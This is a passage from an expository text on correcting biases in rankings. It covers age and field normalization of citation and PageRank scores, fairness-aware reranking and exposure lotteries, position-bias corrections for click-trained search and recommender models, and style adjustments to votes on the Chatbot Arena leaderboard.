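where s is the paper's score and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its cohort. The paper in the first cohort now scores (40 − 10)/5 = 6 and the paper in the second scores (40 − 10)/30 = 1.

The same formula works for PageRank or any other score. *Identification of milestone papers through time-balanced network centrality* also tested dividing PageRank scores by the cohort average alone, but the result was still biased by age because the ratio of σ to μ depends strongly on the papers' age.

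A paper's cohort consists of the roughly 1,000 papers published closest to it in time and, if the collection covers several fields, in the same field. Comparing each paper with all those from the same calendar year left more age bias. It also separates items published days apart in December and January, as Mariani, Medo and Lafond (2017) note in *Early identification of important patents through network centrality*. A very large cohort mixes old and new papers, which brings the age bias back, while a very small one makes the score depend too much on which few papers happen to be neighbours.

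Rescaling changes the top of a ranking a lot. Among physics papers published up to 2009, the newest in PageRank's top 15 was from 1981. After rescaling, the top 15 were published between 1964 and 2002. A 1995 paper on Bose–Einstein condensation, a state of matter that appears near absolute zero, rose from 63rd place to 2nd. The 1957 paper that explained superconductivity fell from 2nd to 36th. Philip Anderson's 1958 paper on how disorder traps electrons, which helped earn him a Nobel Prize, fell from 10th to 335th.

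Anderson's paper probably fell mainly because of the papers published around it. A rescaled score has a ceiling. In a cohort of 1,000, a paper with all the citations would score only √999, or about 31.6. The best physics paper scored 29.96 and the gravitational-wave paper 28.6, so both were already close to the limit. If two papers shared all the citations equally, each would score only about 22.3, because each raises the standard deviation used to rescale the other. The superconductivity paper came out a few months before Anderson's, and the published scores imply almost the same standard deviation for both cohorts.

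So the method penalises great work that appears alongside other great work. Mariani, Medo and Lafond acknowledge this for patents but point out that evidence for periods with unusually many breakthroughs is weak and disputed. Even without such periods, two great papers will sometimes appear close together by chance.

### What the average and the spread leave out

Rescaled scores still failed the strict test on 18 million papers, probably because cohorts with the same mean and standard deviation can differ at the top. Suppose ten papers in a cohort of 1,000 share all the citations equally. Each gets a rescaled score of about 9.9. In another cohort of the same size, 40 papers share all the citations equally, and each gets about 4.9. Both sets of rescaled scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A top ten drawn from the two cohorts would come entirely from the first, but 40 of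 the top 50 would come from the second.

*Quantifying and suppressing ranking bias* suggests that the correction should include further properties of the distribution, such as its skewness.

Another option is to take logarithms first. Within a field and year, citation counts roughly follow a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The mean and the standard deviation describe a bell curve completely, so rescaling the logarithms should align the whole distribution, including the few papers far above average. (Analysts use ln(c + 1), since a paper with no citations has no logarithm.)

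Lu, Li and Shen (2025), in *Revisiting the field normalization approaches and practices*, tested this on 4.5 million papers from 2020 and 2021, using the citations they received in 2022. They compared dividing by the average with rescaling, applying each to both plain counts and logarithms. None of these four corrections was best in every case, but on average the best were rescaled logarithms and plain counts divided by the average.

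The good result for relative counts seems to contradict the earlier study, but the log-normal pattern offers an explanation. If the logarithms of citation counts have the same spread in two fields, one field's counts are a multiple of the other's, and dividing by the average removes the multiple. Lu and colleagues compared papers from only two years and sorted them into narrow topics, so the spreads probably differed less than among 18 million papers of all ages in 19 broad fields. The earlier result is the better guide for a ranking that covers many decades.

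Dividing the logarithms of citation counts by their field's average did badly, although some researchers use this method. Suppose the logarithms average 1 in one field and 3 in another, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. A paper two standard deviations above average scores 3/1 = 3 in the first field and 5/3 ≈ 1.7 in the second, so the method strongly favors top papers from the field that cites less.

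A more thorough method is to replace each score with its percentile within the cohort. Apart from ties, every cohort then has exactly its share of the top 1 percent. But a paper just ahead of the rest of its cohort gets the same score as one far ahead. In Xu and colleagues' tests on milestone papers, percentiles of citation counts within each year did about as well as rescaled citation counts.

All these methods need someone to sort papers into fields. *Source-side* methods avoid this by weighting each citation according to the paper it comes from. In the simplest version, a citation from a paper with 50 references counts for 1/50, much as in PageRank. Lu and colleagues found that even the best of three such methods left a strong correlation between a topic's average corrected score and its average citation count. One reason is that the total weight of each citing paper's references is about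 the same, so in a fast-growing field the weight from many new papers goes to relatively few older ones. Differences in growth explained 63.7 percent of the variation in average scores between fields.

Combining the two approaches worked best in every test. Lu and colleagues weighted the citations, took logarithms and then rescaled them within each topic. Compared with rescaled logarithms alone, this brought 562 of 822 fields closer to their fair share of top papers, while the remaining third or so did not improve. It also moved *Linguistic Inquiry* and the *Cambridge Law Journal* from the bottom half of all journals into the top 20 percent. *Radiologia Medica*, which was on a warning list for suspected citation manipulation, fell from the top 5 percent to below the top 20 percent. That drop may be a useful side effect, since citations from papers with very long reference lists count for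 less, but one journal is little evidence.

### Finding great work early

A correction for age should help new papers most, since the bias affects them most. *Identification of milestone papers* tested this with 87 papers that the editors of *Physical Review Letters* chose as milestones. The researchers recalculated the rankings as they would have been when each milestone was one year old, two years old and so on.

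To compare methods, they used the *average ranking ratio*, which divides a milestone's position under one method by its best position under any method, then averages over all the milestones. A method that ranked every milestone at least as high as the other methods did would have a ratio of 1.

Rescaled PageRank performed much better than plain PageRank for young papers. The gap narrowed as papers aged and disappeared after 18 years, or after 15 years when measured by how many milestones reached the top 1 percent. CiteRank, which favors recent papers, performed slightly better than rescaled PageRank for the first six years but much worse for older papers.

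Mariani, Medo and Lafond repeated the test on 6.2 million US patents. Their list of important patents came from researchers who had consulted engineers, historians and textbooks, and it included the toothbrush and the Game Boy. They followed the 77 patents that were at least 20 years old. One year after issue, PageRank placed these patents on average 20.8 times as far down the list as the best method did, compared with 1.6 times for rescaled PageRank. The gap between PageRank and rescaled PageRank closed after 12 years.

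Patents are harder to judge early because they gather citations slowly. Xu and colleagues reported that, among items with at least three citations, patents took an average of 11.5 years to receive their third, while physics papers took 3.6 years.

Rescaled PageRank also did better than rescaled citation counts on patents and physics papers. To find out why, the patent researchers shuffled the links in their network but kept each patent's number of citations in each period. PageRank's advantage disappeared, so it must come from who cites a patent, not just how often or when it is cited. In high-energy physics, however, rescaled PageRank was no better than rescaled citation counts for the first 18 years of a paper's life.

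Two kinds of error remain. A new paper may reach the top because of a burst of citations that soon ends. Papers called "sleeping beauties" get most of their citations decades late, and comparing them with papers of the same age doesn't identify them any sooner. *Identification of milestone papers* didn't measure how common either error is. It also points out that, after rescaling, a period with ten times as many papers gets ten times as many top places. This is reasonable for journals with strict standards, but less so for a collection that includes new journals that accept nearly everything.

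### When the correction makes results worse

Corrected rankings don't always perform better than uncorrected ones. Dunaiski, Geldenhuys and Visser (2019), in *On the interplay between normalisation, bias, and performance of paper impact metrics*, tested many indicators on papers that had won awards for lasting impact or prizes for outstanding quality, using one database that covers most of science and another that covers only computer science. Summarising the results in *Using test data to evaluate rankings of entities*, Dunaiski (2019) reports that indicators corrected for age were better at finding the award-winning papers shortly after publication, but uncorrected ones were better after five to ten years.

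The patent study has a similar result. On the full network, with patents of every age, rescaled PageRank had the best average ranking ratio by a small margin, but this depended heavily on two patents. One of them, for a method of splicing genes, was 2nd under rescaled PageRank and 1,181st by citation count, which gave citation count a ratio of 590.5 for that patent. Without the two patents, the average ratios were 4.2 for PageRank, 6.1 for rescaled PageRank, 8.1 for citation count and 10.0 for rescaled citation count, so each uncorrected score beat its corrected version.

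This is partly an effect of the test. Once the prize-winning papers are ten years old, a bias towards older papers helps to rank them near the top, as it helped the ranking by age alone in high-energy physics.

The correction may also have removed real differences in quality between periods, and the tests can't separate the two explanations. Whether to use the correction depends on what the ranking is for. Someone looking for promising recent work should use a corrected score, but the correction matters much less for a list of classics. Dunaiski recommends rescaling PageRank for age only when the papers have had less than about seven to ten years to collect citations.

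### Scoring every paper at the same age

Another way to correct for age is to count every paper's citations over the same length of time after publication. In the example of the 20-year-old paper with 100 citations and the one-year-old paper with 30, the older paper had gained 5 a year. If only each paper's first year counts, the newer paper ranks higher, with 30 citations to the older paper's 5.

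In *MIRAI*, Li and Jacobson (2026) use this approach in a system that predicts a paper's impact from its title, abstract and date. They collected nearly 3 million papers from arXiv, where researchers post papers before formal publication. Each paper's target score was ln(1 + C_n), where C_n is the number of citations in its first n years, with n from 1 to 5.

PageRank needs more care because it depends on the whole network. Li and Jacobson grouped papers by the week they came out and ran PageRank on the network as it stood n years later. The average PageRank score is always 1/N, where N is the number of papers, so scores shrink as the network grows. They therefore multiplied each score by N before taking the logarithm. After this multiplication, a paper with a score of 0.00001 among 1 million papers and one with 0.000005 among 2 million both have a score of 10, so the random reader visits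 each of them ten times as often as the average paper.

Li and Jacobson decided against also correcting for field and year, because the available field labels were too coarse and fitted interdisciplinary papers badly, and because averages for recent years can be noisy. They relied on the model to learn such differences from the text and the date. This makes sense for a prediction, but the scores still contain the differences between fields. A five-year citation count favours a field with long reference lists as much as a lifetime count does. It can also favour recent papers if authors now cite more than they used to.

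The other drawback is that a five-year score can't be calculated until a paper is five years old. Rescaling works at any age, though there is little data for very new papers. Li and Jacobson avoid the wait by predicting the score. For papers from early 2021, the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.62 for five-year citations and 0.47 for five-year PageRank. The predictions are useful for sorting many new papers but not accurate enough to judge any one of them.

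### Setting a minimum for each group

Rescaling gives each period roughly its proportional share of the top places. For men and women, or for ethnic groups, designers often aim for proportional shares directly by rearranging the finished list until the top places include enough people from each group. Pelegrina and Pelissari (2026), in *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking*, call such methods *post-processing* because they work on the output of any ranking algorithm.

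It is hard to decide how many is enough. If half of the applicants are women, chance could easily put only one woman in the top four, but it is very unlikely to put only ten in the top 40. FA\*IR, an algorithm that Zehlike, Bonchi and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses a statistical test to decide.

The test compares the ranking with one in which a coin toss decides for each place whether it goes to the protected group, here women. The coin comes up "woman" with probability p, which the designer picks. The chance of m or fewer women in the first k places is then

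F(m; k, p) = Σ C(k, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(k − i), with the sum running from i = 0 to m,

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i places out of k. The minimum for the first k places is the smallest m for which this chance is above a significance level α.

Take p = 0.5 and α = 0.1. The chance that the first three places contain no women is 1/8, or 12.5 percent, which is above 10 percent, so the test allows it. For four places it is 1/16, or 6.25 percent, so the first four must include at least one woman. The minimum numbers for the first ten places are:

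| First k places | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of women | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The algorithm sorts the women and the men separately by score and then fills the list from the top. For each place, it takes the highest-scoring person remaining, unless this would put too few women on the list, in which case it takes the highest-scoring woman remaining. If every man scored higher than every woman, the women would be in places 4, 7 and 9. Within each group, people stay in order of score.

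A ranking has to pass the test at every place, so even a fair one has many chances to fail. If coin tosses filled the ten places, 12.9 percent of lists would fall below the minimum at one or more places, rather than the intended 10 percent. Zehlike, Bonchi and colleagues therefore apply a stricter significance level at each place, so that fair lists fail at the intended rate overall.

The test is lenient. The eight applicants from the example about university interviews would pass, although only one of the four interviews went to a woman. That is sensible for a single list, since one in four can easily be luck. But an employer whose shortlists always had three women in ten would also pass every time, and over a hundred shortlists this could not plausibly be luck. The algorithm only prevents each list from looking too unlikely, so it does not guarantee that women get half the places in the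 long run.

### Equal numbers, unequal attention

Even a list with the right number from each group can put one group mostly at the bottom. The *exposure* of an item is the share of users' attention it can expect from its position. A common formula for it is

exposure = 1/log₂(1 + rank),

which gives 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third and 0.29 for tenth. In the list with women in places 4, 7 and 9, they hold 30 percent of the places but get 23 percent of the exposure.

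*Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) gives an example with six job candidates. The three men have relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, so the men's average is only 0.03 higher. Sorting by relevance puts the men in the first three places, which gives them a mean exposure of (1 + 0.63 + 0.5)/3 = 0.71. The women's is (0.43 + 0.39 + 0.36)/3 = 0.39, a little over half as much.

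No fixed order can make the men's and women's averages equal, because first place is worth so much. If a man comes first and the other two men take the last two places, the men still average 0.58 and the women 0.52.

### Ranking by lottery

Singh and Joachims solve this by showing different users different orders. Suppose half of the employers see the list man, woman, man, woman, man, woman, with each group in order of relevance, and the other half see the same list with the man and woman in each pair swapped. Every candidate then gets the same exposure as their counterpart in the other group, and both groups average 0.55.

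The usual measure of a list's usefulness is the sum of each candidate's relevance multiplied by their exposure. Sorting by relevance gives 2.581 and the lottery averages 2.570, so the lottery reduces the list's usefulness to employers by less than half a percent.

For longer lists, a computer has to find the best lottery. The method uses a table P with a row for every item and a column for every place, where P_ij is the probability that item i gets place j. Each row and each column must add up to 1. The expected usefulness is

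Σ u_i P_ij v_j,

summed over all items and places, where u_i is the item's relevance and v_j is the exposure of place j. This is a simple sum of the unknown probabilities, and so is each group's exposure. Finding the most useful table that meets the fairness condition is therefore a *linear program*, a kind of problem that standard software solves quickly. A theorem guarantees that any such table matches a lottery over complete orders, and the system draws one order from it for each user.

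The lottery picks whole lists instead of adding random noise to the scores, so it can pair a man and a woman in every list.

The fairness condition is a choice, and Singh and Joachims also consider making exposure proportional to relevance. In the example, the men would get slightly more exposure than the women, in the ratio 0.79 to 0.76, and about 57 percent of employers would see the list with a man on top. This condition requires accurate relevance scores. If the scores understate the women's relevance, the women will get too little exposure.

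Rezk and colleagues describe a related proposal by Diaz and colleagues, which draws rankings at random according to each document's estimated relevance. The reasoning, which doesn't depend on groups, is that relevance estimates are uncertain, so a fixed order always gives the better place to a document with a tiny and possibly mistaken lead.

A lottery suits a search engine or a job site, where many people see the results and the effects of chance average out. It does little for a university that admits students once a year from a single list, because the half of the applicants who lose the draw can't make up for it in a later one.

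### What reordering costs

The loss in the six-candidate example was small because the candidates were nearly equal in relevance. If the women's relevance had been 0.40, 0.39 and 0.38, the same lottery would have caused employers a loss of 8.8 percent. Similarly, minimum numbers cause no loss if the list already meets them. Otherwise, the loss grows with the gap in relevance between the last person who gets in and the person who would have got in instead.

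These figures assume that the scores are correct. If the scores rank women lower than they deserve, reordering may improve the list, as it did in one version of the example with two fields and a hundred places.

Reordering also requires a label for each person or paper. Age and field labels are easy to get for papers, but an employer may not know an applicant's ethnicity or may not be allowed to ask. Guessing it from names works badly for small groups. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 applicants belong to a minority, and a program guesses correctly for 90 percent of people in each group. It labels 90 minority applicants correctly but also labels 90 of the other 900 as minority. If the employer reserves ten places for people with the minority label, about five will go to people outside the minority.

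Pelegrina and Pelissari propose a method that uses a different kind of uncertainty, about how much each ranking criterion should count. Employers who rank staff on several criteria, such as competence and leadership, rarely know exactly how much weight to give each one. The method draws many sets of weights at random, ranks everyone under each set, and gives the fairer rankings more influence on the final order. In their experiments, this improved the protected groups' representation near the top. The method is attractive when several weightings are equally defensible, but it lets the goal of a balanced list influence which criteria count for more, and designers should disclose this.

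### Items that never reach the list

In search systems that fetch candidates with a fast method before ranking them, reordering can only use what that first stage picked.

Suppose the first stage returns 20 documents, and only two come from a group that wrote half of the relevant ones. Even if the system ranks those two first and second, they get only 23 percent of the total exposure. That ranking would also be strange, because the two might not be the best documents. The group's other relevant documents get no exposure.

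According to Rezk and colleagues, Jaenich and colleagues found the same problem in experiments. Fair reordering was unlikely to fully correct unequal exposure between groups from the first stage, because a document's inclusion in the candidate set mattered more than its position in the final list. They propose predicting how much exposure a query will give each group, so that developers can change the first stage for the queries that need it.

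## Correcting rankings learned from clicks and votes

When scores come from clicks, developers can estimate how much of each item's click rate is due to its position and correct for that before ranking. Reordering the ranked items afterward can't repair wrong scores.

Suppose a search engine always shows item A first and item B second, and 30 percent of users click on A while 20 percent click on B. If everyone looks at the first item but only half look at the second, then 0.2/0.5 = 40 percent of the users who see B click on it, compared with 30 percent for A. B is therefore the better item and should be ranked first.

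*Inverse propensity weighting* makes this correction click by click. The *propensity* of a position is the probability that a user looks at it, and the method weights each click by 1 divided by the propensity of its position. Among 1,000 users, A's 300 clicks count once each and B's 200 clicks count twice each, for a total of 400. Under the examination hypothesis, the probability of a click is the item's relevance times the propensity, so dividing by the propensity gives the relevance on average.

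Relevance estimates get very noisy far down the list. If only 1 percent of users look at a position, an item there with a relevance of 0.4 gets about 4 clicks from 1,000 users, and each click counts 100 times. Chance can easily add or remove two clicks, which would move the estimate to 0.6 or 0.2. In second place, chance typically moves the estimate by only about 0.025.

### Two explanations for the same clicks

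The 40 percent figure depends on how many users look at second place. If 80 percent do, B's relevance is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and A should stay on top. The log records the same rates either way, 30 percent for A and 20 percent for B. Data from a million more users would make those rates more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

A model is *identifiable* if no two sets of parameter values predict the same data. This model is not, because it has three unknowns (the relevance of A, the relevance of B and the attention that second place gets) and the log contains only two numbers.

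The search engine can find out which item should lead by showing A in second place to some randomly chosen users. If 15 percent of them click on it, which is half of A's usual rate, then half of users look at second place and B should lead. If 24 percent click, then 80 percent look and A should lead. The users are a random sample, so A is as relevant to them as to everyone else, and only its position can explain the change. The experiment also loses at most one click per 100 users here. The usual order brings 50 clicks per 100 users, while the swapped order brings 49 if A is the better item and 55 if B is.

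In longer lists, not every item has to appear in every position. Hager and colleagues, extending a result by Chen and colleagues, treat the positions as a network in which two positions are linked if some item has appeared in both. The model is identifiable if these links connect all the positions. Suppose swaps show that second place gets half as much attention as first, and third place gets 60 percent as much as second. Third place must then get 30 percent as much as first, even if no item has ever moved between those two. But if the only swaps are between places 1 and 2 and between places 3 and 4, nobody can tell how much attention the top two places get compared with the bottom two.

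### Two-tower models

Teams at YouTube, Airbnb and Yandex use *two-tower models*, which estimate the effects of position and relevance together:

P(click) = σ(θ_k + γ_qd), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. θ_k represents the effect of position k, and γ_qd represents the relevance of document d to query q. The two terms usually come from separate neural networks, or "towers". Developers train both towers on clicks, then discard the position tower and rank new results by γ_qd alone.

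In the example, A's click rate of 30 percent corresponds to a sum γ + θ of −0.85, and B's 20 percent to −1.39. Let θ₁ be 0, so that A's γ is −0.85. B's γ is −0.39 if θ₂ is −1, which ranks B above A, but −1.19 if θ₂ is −0.2, which ranks A above B. Both values of θ₂ predict the same clicks. If A is also shown in second place and 15 percent of users click on it there, θ₂ must be −0.89, so B's γ is −0.50 and B ranks above A.

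Setting θ₁ to 0 is harmless because adding a constant to every θ and subtracting it from every γ changes neither the predicted clicks nor the order of the documents.

The formula differs slightly in form from the examination hypothesis. In the example, moving an item to second place multiplies its odds of a click by 0.41 under the formula, whereas it halves the probability under the examination hypothesis. The difference is small for B, since the two-tower model predicts that 38 percent of users would click on it in first place instead of 40 percent. But for an item that 90 percent of users click in first place, the two-tower model predicts that 79 percent would click in second place, while the examination hypothesis predicts 45 percent.

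Most two-tower models calculate γ from a document's features, such as how well its title matches the query. Hager and colleagues prove that these models can do without swaps if similar documents appear in different positions. Suppose two versions of a model fit the clicks equally well, and let Δ_k be the difference between their values of θ_k. If a document with features x₁ appears in position k and one with features x₂ appears in position m, then

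|Δ_k − Δ_m| ≤ 2L‖x₁ − x₂‖,

where L limits how quickly the relevance score can change as the features change. If the two documents have identical features, the right-hand side is zero and the effect is the same as that of a swap. The more alike they are, the less room there is for a second explanation.

Each extra feature makes documents less alike and the model harder to identify, but a model with too few features may describe relevance badly. Other influences on attention make identification harder still. With five positions, three types of content and two types of device, there are 30 combinations to connect.

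### When the model is wrong

Hager and colleagues found that the old ranking does no harm to a correct, identifiable model. This is because the old ranking affects training by determining how often each document appears in each position, and so how much each combination counts. Fitting a straight line to points on a graph works the same way. If all the points lie exactly on a line, counting some of them ten times changes nothing. If they don't, the line moves towards the points that count most.

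To test this, the researchers used MSLR30K, a collection of 31,531 queries from Microsoft's search engine Bing, in which experts rated the relevance of documents from 0 to 4. They simulated a million user sessions for each training run. The simulated users clicked according to the two-tower formula with θ_k = −ln k, so the researchers could compare their estimates with the true effect of each position. A strong ranker ordered the documents, except in a chosen share of sessions where the order was random.

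When the model matched the simulated users, it recovered the true position effects. Models that scored documents by their features recovered them even if every session showed the same order. A model with a separate number for each document failed when the order never changed, but succeeded when some sessions had a random order. The amount of randomness made no further difference.

The researchers then made the model wrong in three ways. They fitted a linear model to relevance that wasn't linear. They trained on only 100 of the 136 features the old ranker had used, the same mistake as the team that dropped a feature its recommender had relied on. And they had the old ranking follow the experts' ratings directly, though no model could fully predict those ratings from the features.

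The estimates were biased in all three cases, and the bias grew as the share of random orders fell. It was just as large when the old ranker put the worst documents first. So the bias comes from systematic placement, whether or not the old ranking was good.

The third mistake caused some of the earlier concern that good rankers produce bad training data. Researchers had simulated strong rankers by sorting documents by the experts' ratings. When Hager and colleagues instead used a neural network that was trained on those ratings but ranked documents using only their features, most of the effect disappeared.

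Their remedy is to weight every showing of a document, clicked or not, by

1/π(d, k | q),

where π is the probability that the old ranking put document d in position k for query q. This corrects for where the ranker put documents, while the usual weighting corrects for where users looked. If a document appeared 900 times in first place and 100 times in second, its showings count 1.11 times and 10 times, so each place has a total weight of 1,000.

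The weights had no effect when the order was fixed, because they can't make up for showings that never happened. Once the order included some randomness, the estimates no longer depended on the old ranking, but they were still slightly wrong because weighting doesn't correct a model that misdescribes relevance.

This will be harder on real search engines. The researchers calculated π by counting showings, which is easy with a million simulated sessions but not for a query that few people type. All the simulated users also clicked according to the two-tower formula, so the simulations don't cover errors caused by real users who behave differently, such as those who stop at the first good result.

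### Learning from the old ranker's irregularities

Some companies have only the log of a fixed ranking and don't want to show random results. Islam and colleagues offer them a method based on *control functions*, a technique from econometrics. It has three steps:

1. Fit a model that predicts each item's old position from its features, and take the difference between the actual and the predicted position. If items like this one usually came third and this one came seventh, the difference is 4.
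2. Train the click model on the features plus some extra terms. Each extra term multiplies one feature, measured from its average for that query, by the difference from the first step.
3. Set the extra terms to zero when ranking new items.

The extra terms are meant to absorb the clicks that an item gained or lost through its unexplained placement. Islam and colleagues point out that the difference alone wouldn't be enough, because it contains no information beyond the old position and the features. The method therefore works only if the old ranker's errors are larger for some kinds of item than for others, such as rare queries or new products. A statistical test found such differences in three public datasets.

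The method also requires the features to be unrelated to any unrecorded causes of clicks. Islam and colleagues argue that this holds because the features exist before anybody clicks. But a product's past sales also exist before the next click, and they may depend on its brand's fame, which also attracts clicks and may not be in the data. A click log can't show whether the condition holds.

### Causes that nobody recorded

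Unrecorded causes are also a problem for weighting. In recommender systems, the propensity is usually the probability that a user has rated or responded to an item, and developers estimate it from what they know about the user and the item. If a user's income affects which products they see and how they respond, and the system has no record of income, the estimated propensities will be wrong.

A common safeguard against wrong propensities is the *doubly robust* method, which combines weighting with a model's prediction of each rating. Suppose a user would rate a film 4, the model predicts 3, and the propensity, the chance that the user rates the film, is 0.2. Plain weighting gives 4/0.2 = 20 if the rating exists and 0 if it doesn't, which averages 4. The doubly robust estimate adds the weighted error to the prediction, giving 3 + (4 − 3)/0.2 = 8 if the rating exists and 3 if it doesn't. This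 also averages 4 but varies much less. If the prediction is exactly right, the estimate is right whatever propensity is used. If the prediction and the propensity are both wrong, the estimate is generally biased, and a hidden cause can make both wrong.

Ding and colleagues responded with the Robust Deconfounder, which accepts that the propensities are uncertain and limits by how much. It lets hidden causes multiply or divide the odds of a response by at most Γ, so the correct weight lies between

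1 + (1/p − 1)/Γ and 1 + (1/p − 1)Γ.

For an estimated propensity of 0.2, the usual weight is 5. If Γ is 2, the correct weight could be anywhere from 3 to 9. Developers then train the model to do as well as possible under the worst weights in this range.

*PUID* (Li, 2026) gives each user-item pair its own Γ, since a system knows more about some users than others. Nobody can measure a hidden cause, so Li assumes that hidden characteristics matter in proportion to recorded ones, and bases Γ on how well the recorded ones predict whether a response exists. The published formula is not fully consistent with Li's argument that hidden causes should matter less where the recorded characteristics predict responses well, because it gives those cases a larger Γ.

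The method improved the rankings somewhat. Li tested it on ratings that users had given to randomly chosen items, and measured how often the system ranked an item the user liked above one they didn't. For songs, it did so 58.7 percent of the time without correction, 59.3 with plain weighting, 61.0 with one Γ for everybody and 61.4 with individual values. For coats, the figures were 66.1, 66.3, 66.7 and 67.6 percent.

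Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems*, object that a range of weights can't guarantee an unbiased result. They instead assume that the hidden influences on whether users respond and on what they like follow a joint normal distribution, and estimate the correlation between them. This can give an unbiased result if the assumption is true, but nobody can check it for the missing ratings.

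### What happens with real clicks

Islam and colleagues trained several corrections on clicks from Baidu and compared the resulting rankings with experts' ratings. The table gives their results for neural networks. Both measures, NDCG and ERR, are higher when relevant results are nearer the top. NDCG depends on the whole top ten, and ERR depends mostly on how soon a reader finds a good result.

| Correction | NDCG | ERR |
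|---|---|---|
| None | 0.415 | 0.223 |
| Weighting (DLA) | 0.434 | 0.213 |
| Weighting plus a guess (MULTR) | 0.437 | 0.222 |
| Weighting that allows for confounding (UPE) | 0.442 | 0.222 |
| Older econometric method (PIJD) | 0.475 | 0.247 |
| Two-tower model (PAL) | 0.502 | 0.262 |
| Weighting (REM) | 0.532 | 0.279 |
| Control function | 0.553 | 0.291 |

Every correction raised NDCG, but three of the seven did not improve ERR. The choice of model mattered as much as some of the corrections. An uncorrected model built from decision trees had an NDCG of 0.454, higher than three of the corrected neural networks.

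These results also depended on expert ratings, which Islam and colleagues used to choose each method's settings. Most search engines have few such ratings. In a test with simulated clicks, the researchers chose the rival methods' settings using clicks instead. DLA's lead over no correction on ERR shrank from 0.045 to 0.003, and UPE and REM fell below no correction. The control function did better than most, but it had an advantage because only its settings came from clicks that the researchers had first corrected for position effects.

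Corrections can also make rankings less accurate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested corrections in *ConAlign* on logs from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, using videos that the app had inserted at random. Without correction, the system ranked a video the user clicked above one they didn't 56.2 percent of the time. Weighting lowered this to 54.2 percent and the doubly robust method to 46.6 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

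In Li's experiments on another Kuaishou dataset, weighting did raise the same measure, from 67.8 to 74.5 percent. But Li made the biased training data by deleting responses according to estimated propensities, so the data had the kind of bias that weighting is designed to remove.

Kuaishou now continuously inserts a randomly chosen video at a random place in a small share of its feeds, and it trains part of its recommender on the responses. On the test with random videos, this method was right 63.7 percent of the time. In a live test on 10 percent of users, it raised the number of daily users by 0.069 percent (95% interval 0.01 to 0.13) and the number of videos watched to the end by 0.28 percent. These gains are small, but the researchers point out that most changes to a mature recommender don't improve retention at all.

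### Votes on AI models

Leaderboards of AI models have the same problem with votes that search engines have with clicks. On the best-known one, Chatbot Arena, a user types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The *Bradley–Terry model* turns these votes into scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B),

where β is a model's score. If A's score is 0.4 higher than B's, A should win about 60 percent of the votes.

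Voters may also favour answers that are long or neatly formatted. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that then ran the site, describes a version with added terms:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …).

Each z is a difference in style between the two answers, and each γ is the effect of that difference on the vote. The formula has the same structure as the two-tower formula, with one part for what the ranking should reflect and another for what it shouldn't.

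LMSYS measured the difference in length between two answers as (length of A − length of B)/(length of A + length of B), then put it on a common scale with the other terms, the differences in the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. Before scaling, answers of 520 and 500 words differ by 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 words differ by 0.33.

Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, which means that if two models are equally strong, the one whose answer is one unit longer on the common scale wins about 56 percent of votes. The coefficient for lists was 0.111 when the regression left out length but only 0.031 when it included length, so much of the apparent preference for lists was probably a preference for longer answers.

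The table shows how the ranks of five models changed. Models whose scores were too close to separate shared a rank.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Developers have since replaced these models, but the size of the changes is still informative. Three models that were tied for sixth place ended up as many as 14 places apart. Claude 3 Opus gained more from the adjustment for formatting than from the one for length, even though length had the larger coefficient. How far a model moves depends on both how much voters care about style and how the model's style differs from its rivals'.

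Small differences in score can also mean large differences in rank. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that removing a tiny share of the votes, picked to have the greatest effect, can change the order at the top. Arena, as the site is now called, shows each model's rank alongside the best and worst ranks it could plausibly have. This range accounts for chance variation in the votes but not for the choice of which style terms to include.

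The set of features that rankings adjust for has grown over time. In 2025, Arena tested adjusting its rankings for emojis and tone. A language model classified the tone of each answer on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The adjustment lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64 percent of their contests.

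In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into contests between two models partway through. In these votes, users favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had already been talking to. Arena added a correction term for each effect. The advantage of being on the left should roughly cancel out if every model appears there equally often, but the advantage of a familiar company doesn't, because it helps the companies whose models people use most. However, people may use a company's models because they find them better, in which case the company term also removes some real preference.

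### When style is part of quality

Correcting for length and formatting can remove real differences in quality. A document's position on a page is not part of its relevance, so a search engine can remove the effect of position without losing anything. But a longer answer may be longer because it explains more, and headings may make it easier to use. LMSYS gives the example of a model that works through a problem step by step, which can make its answer both longer and more accurate. Adjusting for length would then penalise the model for the reasoning that improved its answer.

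Suppose extra length raises an answer's score by 0.25, with 0.15 coming from useful content and 0.10 from looking thorough. A model that writes such answers then scores 0.10 too high on the plain leaderboard and 0.15 too low on the length-adjusted one. If both parts are positive, the fair score lies between the two, so a model that does well on both leaderboards, as ChatGPT-4o did, probably deserves its place.

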